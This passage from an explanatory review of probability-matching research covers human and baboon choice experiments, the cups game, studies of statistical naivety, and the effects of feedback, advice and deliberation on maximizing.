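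All 20 baboons eventually maximized in both the two-shape and three-shape versions, though they had 2,400 trials in each. Among people, 5 of 20 maximized by the end of 240 trials with two shapes, and 12 of 20 did with three. Doubling the number of trials gave similar results, with 13 of 39 maximizing with two shapes and 26 of 39 with three.

Saldana and colleagues think people stopped looking for patterns because a third shape made the search harder. The lower reward rate from matching probably doesn't explain the change. Matching earns a reward on 53.5% of trials with three shapes, compared with 58% with two, but people behaved in much the same way when they could correct each mistake and still collect the reward. (Under this rule, most of the baboons stopped maximizing and often just touched the same part of the screen.) A third shape also makes matching itself harder, because there are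 three proportions to track. The experiment did not measure whether people were searching for patterns, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Apophenia is the tendency to see patterns in random events. In the first experiment of *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2017), 120 people predicted which of two light bulbs would come on in each of 420 trials. The researchers told some participants that there was no pattern and told some the odds. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had believed in a pattern and how far they had relied on intuition or strategy.

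Across two experiments, people who reported relying more on strategy consistently maximized more. Neither their belief in a pattern nor the researchers' attempts to change that belief had a significant effect. Another analysis seemed to link this belief to matching, but Ellerby and Tunney traced this to an unexpected relation between belief in a pattern and people's estimates of the odds.

The finding about strategy fits the intuition account, though maximizers may have found it easier to describe what they did as a strategy. The finding about patterns is more informative because it comes from a long learning task, where searching for a pattern should matter most. Still, telling people that there is no pattern may not convince them. Peterson and Ulehla (1965) found more maximizing when they used dice to show clearly that the outcomes were random. And a person who had searched for 400 trials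 without success might well have stopped believing in a pattern before answering the questionnaire.

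## What gets people to maximize, and do they see why?

If people match only because maximizing doesn't occur to them, describing it should be enough to get them to maximize. Koehler and James favor this explanation, which depends on strategy availability, or how readily a strategy comes to mind. According to a newer explanation, statistical naivety, many people would not see that maximizing works better even when shown both strategies.

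### The cups game

In 2010, Koehler and James invited 84 students into a tent to look for dollar coins. Ten pairs of cups stood on a table, each with one green cup and one red. For each pair, the experimenter had rolled a die with seven green faces and three red ones and hidden a coin under the cup of that color. The students placed a ring over one cup in each pair, knowing they could keep any coins they found. They made all ten choices before the experimenter lifted a cup, so earlier results could not influence later choices.

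Of the 84 students, 36 (43%) chose the likelier color every time and 22 (26%) matched exactly, choosing it seven times. Before lifting the cups, the experimenter described two players, one who had maximized and one who had matched. The students then said which player they thought would earn more and whose strategy they would use next time. Most students chose maximizing for both questions. Of the 21 exact matchers who answered, 9 said that maximizing would earn more, and 9 said they would maximize next time.

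Koehler and James call this "underthinking", because these students recognized a better strategy that they had not thought of themselves. They contrast it with "overthinking", in which people consider maximizing but reject it as too simple or too boring, or because it guarantees some wrong predictions. Someone who had rejected maximizing for these reasons might admit that it earns more but would plan to match again.

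The matchers' answers do not show that matchers in general recognize the better strategy when they see it. The question had only two possible answers, so students who were guessing would have picked maximizing about half the time. Of the 21 matchers, 9 picked it, slightly less than half. Some may have been reluctant to admit a mistake, as Koehler and James suggest.

The students also took the CRT. Only 2 of the 18 who got every problem wrong had maximized, compared with 17 of the 23 who got all three right. The gap was smaller when the students compared the two strategies. Eleven of the 18 low scorers and 19 of 21 high scorers said that maximizing would earn more. CRT scores seem to predict who comes up with maximizing better than they predict who accepts it, although 11 out of 18 is not far from what guessing would produce.

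### Describing both strategies first

In a second experiment with 158 students, about half compared matching with maximizing before they played. Of those who did, 53% maximized on every pair, compared with 35% of the others. The difference was similar whether a correct guess earned 25 cents or a dollar. The effect of the comparison is better evidence for strategy availability than the answers students gave after playing, because a reminder should not affect people who have already considered maximizing and rejected it.

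Asking students to compare the strategies before the game doesn't seem to have taught them that maximizing earns more. After the game, 76% of the students who had compared the strategies first said maximizing would earn more, as did 79% of the others. But among the students who gave this answer, 69% of those who had heard about maximizing before playing had used it, compared with 44% of the others.

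Students who scored zero on the CRT did not benefit from comparing the strategies before the game. Only 8 of 18 picked maximizing, compared with 24 of the 28 students with perfect scores. But 15 of the 21 zero scorers who first compared the strategies after playing picked maximizing. Playing the game may have helped them see the advantage of maximizing, but these groups are too small to be sure.

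Koehler and James used the results to divide people into roughly four groups. About 20% ("intuitionists") thought matching would earn more even when they saw both strategies, and about 40% ("rationalists") would maximize without help. The remaining 40% recognized that maximizing was better but would not have thought of it themselves. Since about 60% of people maximized after comparing the strategies, half of this last group must have switched to maximizing ("swayable") and the other half must not have ("conflicted").

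These figures are loosely rounded, and the actual values are closer to 22% intuitionists, 35% rationalists, 18% swayable and 25% conflicted. Each student played under only one condition, so the researchers could not identify which students were swayable. The division assumes that the two halves of the sample were alike and that comparing the strategies never discouraged anyone from maximizing.

It also takes the students' answers at face value. If the 22% who picked matching were guessing, about as many others may have picked maximizing by luck. Many of the conflicted students may then never have seen why maximizing is better. Others may have wanted a challenge. Newell and colleagues quote a participant in a 1955 experiment who thought that "the real skill comes in winning on the right", although the left side won more often.

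### Making people think harder

If deliberation leads people to maximize, encouraging them to think should make more of them maximize, even if nobody mentions the strategy. The most direct evidence Koehler and James know of is a 2007 experiment with Rubinstein's problem of guessing the colors of five cards. The researchers compared the task to a lottery for one group, and told the other that it was a test of statistical competence and advised them to take their time and carefully reconsider their first answers. In the statistical test group, 43% maximized and 37% matched, compared with 15% and 61% in the lottery group.

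The second group differed in two ways, so either the extra thought or the mention of statistics could have made the difference. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, tested six reasoning errors, including matching, and their results suggest that urging people to think has only a small effect by itself. They told some participants to reflect deeply on each problem and others to give the first answer that came to mind. The reflective group answered 61.6% of the problems correctly, the control group 58.9% and the fast group 52.2%. The difference between the reflective and control groups was statistically significant in only some of the analyses.

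At least a day earlier, the 1,706 participants had answered simpler questions that tested whether they knew the relevant rules. Those who knew the rule for a problem did better on it, but the instruction to reflect did not help them noticeably more than it helped others. Lawson and colleagues pooled the six errors in these analyses, so the results for matching might differ. Still, the pooled results make it doubtful that reconsidering alone could almost triple the rate of maximizing. Calling the card problem a statistics test may have helped mainly by showing people what sort of knowledge to use.

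Koehler and James describe two other ways of improving people's predictions. Fantino and Esfandiari (2002) told participants that they would later have to recommend a strategy to someone else, which increased maximizing. Taylor, Landy and Ross (2012) gave people a causal explanation of why one outcome was more likely. This reduced matching, though people typically still fell short of maximizing on every trial. Koehler and James think both methods may work by encouraging deliberation. But having to recommend a strategy may instead help by suggesting that there is a best one to find, and knowing the cause of an outcome might draw attention away from the proportions.

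### What matchers expect to earn

Barlow, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Probability matching and statistical naïveté*, tested more directly whether people understand the advantage of maximizing. They asked participants to predict what each strategy would earn, so participants could answer that the two would do equally well. Asking which strategy was better would have implied that one of them was.

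In the first experiment, 226 American adults read online about Pat, who was looking for ten quarters. As in the cups game, each quarter was under one of two cups, and a spinner with seven green sections and three purple ones had determined which. Participants chose the cups for Pat, then predicted how many quarters people would find on average by matching, by maximizing, or by choosing five cups of each color. The researchers counted six to eight green choices as matching and nine or ten as maximizing. A second experiment with 228 people changed only how participants entered their choices.

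| | Predicted for matching | Predicted for maximizing | Predicted for five of each | Ranked all three correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 5.8 | 7 | 5 | |
| Matchers, first experiment | 5.87 | 5.98 | 4.46 | 31% |
| Maximizers, first experiment | 5.18 | 6.86 | 3.75 | 76% |
| Matchers, second experiment | 5.77 | 6.04 | 4.35 | 33% |
| Maximizers, second experiment | 5.39 | 6.70 | 3.86 | 68% |

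On average, the matchers predicted the result of their own strategy almost exactly, but they expected maximizing to find about one quarter fewer than it does. They apparently didn't see that choosing green every time finds seven quarters on average. But these averages may hide very different individual answers, with some matchers expecting to find seven quarters by matching and others far fewer.

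Some of the 31% of matchers who ranked the strategies correctly may have been guessing. As a group, matchers knew that choosing five of each color was the worst strategy, and a person who knew only that would have a fair chance of putting the other two in the right order. Some maximizers didn't understand their own choice either, since about a quarter of them ranked the strategies wrongly in the first experiment and about a third in the second.

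The rate of maximizing fell from 45% in the first experiment to 19% in the second. In the first, participants clicked on green or purple for each of the ten pairs, so someone in a hurry could click straight down one side and count as a maximizer. Barlow and colleagues therefore had people in the second experiment type how many cups of each color Pat should choose. But asking for two numbers that add up to ten may encourage people to enter the seven and three they expect, as in expectation matching, so neither figure can be taken as the natural rate of maximizing. Matchers and maximizers differed in understanding with both formats, so careless clicking cannot explain that difference.

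A third experiment, with 453 people, tested whether seeing the strategies before choosing would help people maximize. Participants who predicted the strategies' earnings before choosing maximized more often than those who chose first, but matching was still the most common strategy. The group that had chosen first then made a second set of choices, for another player. Matchers who had ranked the strategies correctly were more likely to switch to maximizing than those who hadn't, yet most of them continued to match. Many of the matchers who switched had ranked the strategies wrongly, so they seem to have adopted maximizing without understanding its advantage.

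Matchers might also have adjusted their predictions to justify choices they had already made. If so, people who predicted the earnings before choosing should have given different answers from those who predicted them afterward, but the two groups' average predictions did not differ significantly. This check is not conclusive, because matchers may have exaggerated the value of matching and maximizers the value of maximizing, and these distortions could partly cancel out in the averages.

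The strategy availability explanation best fits people who maximize once someone mentions it and who can tell that it pays more. They are probably a minority of matchers. At most about 18% of all the students in the cups game changed their choices, and some of these may have just followed a suggestion. Statistical naivety fits the roughly two thirds of matchers in Barlow and colleagues' first two experiments who could not rank the strategies correctly. Neither explanation fits people who rank them correctly and still match. The sizes of these groups will vary between studies, since the students mostly played for real dollars, while the online participants advised an imaginary player.

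Both explanations can also be true of the same person, because someone who doesn't see why maximizing pays more is unlikely to come up with it. It is less clear whether misjudging the payoffs makes people match in the first place. Gal and Baron's participants rarely mentioned calculating payoffs when they explained their choices. It is not known whether people consider payoffs without a researcher's prompting, so the predictions that Barlow and colleagues' participants made may not have influenced their earlier choices. Naivety more clearly explains why people continue to match after seeing the alternative. Barlow and colleagues' work appears to have no published reply or replication so far.

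### Feedback, practice and advice

Matchers who don't see why maximizing is better might still learn to do it through experience. Shanks and colleagues gave people large payments, regular feedback and extensive training in a learning task, and found that all three contributed to maximizing. After every 50 trials, participants saw how often they had been right and how often the best strategy would have been. According to Koehler and James, 6 of 16 people in an experiment with 300 trials predicted the more likely outcome at least 50 times in a row, as did 8 of 12 in an experiment with 1,800 trials. The longer experiment gave people more opportunities to do so.

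Shanks and colleagues see their results as support for rational choice theory. Koehler and James are more struck by how hard it was for people to find and stick to the best strategy, even with repeated reminders that they could do better. Both views are reasonable, since people can learn to maximize but shouldn't need hundreds of trials to do so if all they lack is a simple idea.

Newell and colleagues combined feedback with the question from the cups game about which strategy would win more money. In their first experiment, 123 students predicted 50 rolls of a real die with the same odds as in that game. Students who answered the question before predicting chose the more likely color 8.3 times out of ten, compared with 7.9 for the others. Seeing the result of each roll made no significant difference.

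The second experiment had 100 students and 300 rolls of a virtual die. Over the first 50 rolls, students who had compared the strategies chose the likelier color 83% of the time, while the others chose it 77% of the time. By the last 50 rolls, having compared the strategies no longer had a significant effect, but feedback did. Students who saw the results chose the likelier color 87% of the time, while those who didn't chose it 78% of the time. Newell and colleagues conclude that describing the strategies helps early and feedback helps later. The evidence that the early advantage faded is weaker than the evidence that feedback helped later, because the change in that advantage over the 300 rolls was not significant.

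They also fitted a learning model in which each color has a strength *q* that fades over time and increases when a prediction of that color is rewarded:

*q*(next) = (1 − *φ*) *q*(now) + *r*

Here *φ* is the rate of fading, and *r* is the reward if the person chose that color, or zero otherwise. The greater a color's strength compared with the other's, the more likely the person is to choose it. In one version of the model, advice gives the better color extra initial strength that fades, while in the other it increases the reward for each correct prediction of that color. Only the first version produced stable estimates, which fits an early effect of advice. But the second reproduced the students' overall choice rates more closely, and the estimates for students with and without advice did not differ significantly. The model therefore provides little evidence that the effect of advice fades.

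Feedback helped even students who had correctly picked maximizing before the first roll. They already knew about the strategy and believed it would win more, so strategy availability can't explain their improvement. Perhaps seeing the results made them more confident in maximizing, or being rewarded for the likelier color gradually changed their choices. Koehler and James suggest testing for reward learning without understanding by asking people who have drifted toward maximizing which strategy is best. If they still say matching, their choices have improved without a change in their beliefs.

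Even telling people what to do has a limited effect. Birnbaum and Wakcher (2002) had 526 people predict simulated horse races or abstract events in five games of 100 trials, after a practice game. Some were advised to find the more likely horse and stick with it, some were told the odds, and some were asked to imagine winning or losing $100 on each race. People given none of these instructions were right about 62% of the time, and people given all three were right 68% of the time. Always choosing the likelier outcome would have been right 72% of the time. The strategy advice and the odds both helped, but accuracy did not improve over the five games.

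Asking people to imagine the money, with no other advice, made them less accurate than giving them no advice. Birnbaum and Wakcher suggest that it may have encouraged them to try complicated theories about the sequence. Many participants wrote that they had looked for a pattern or followed a feeling about what would come next. When the researchers asked for one more prediction at the end of each game, people chose the more likely outcome much more consistently. Many evidently knew which outcome to bet on but did not choose it on every trial.

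There is little evidence on whether learning about maximizing helps with other problems. In the second cups experiment, students also chose between an urn with one gold ball out of ten and another with nine out of a hundred. The first gives a better chance of drawing gold, but the second is tempting because it has more gold balls. Students who had compared maximizing and matching before the game favored the better urn more strongly than the others did. Koehler and James had not expected this, and making the comparison did not improve students' CRT scores. Students answered the urn questions in the same session as the game, so the effect may have been brief.
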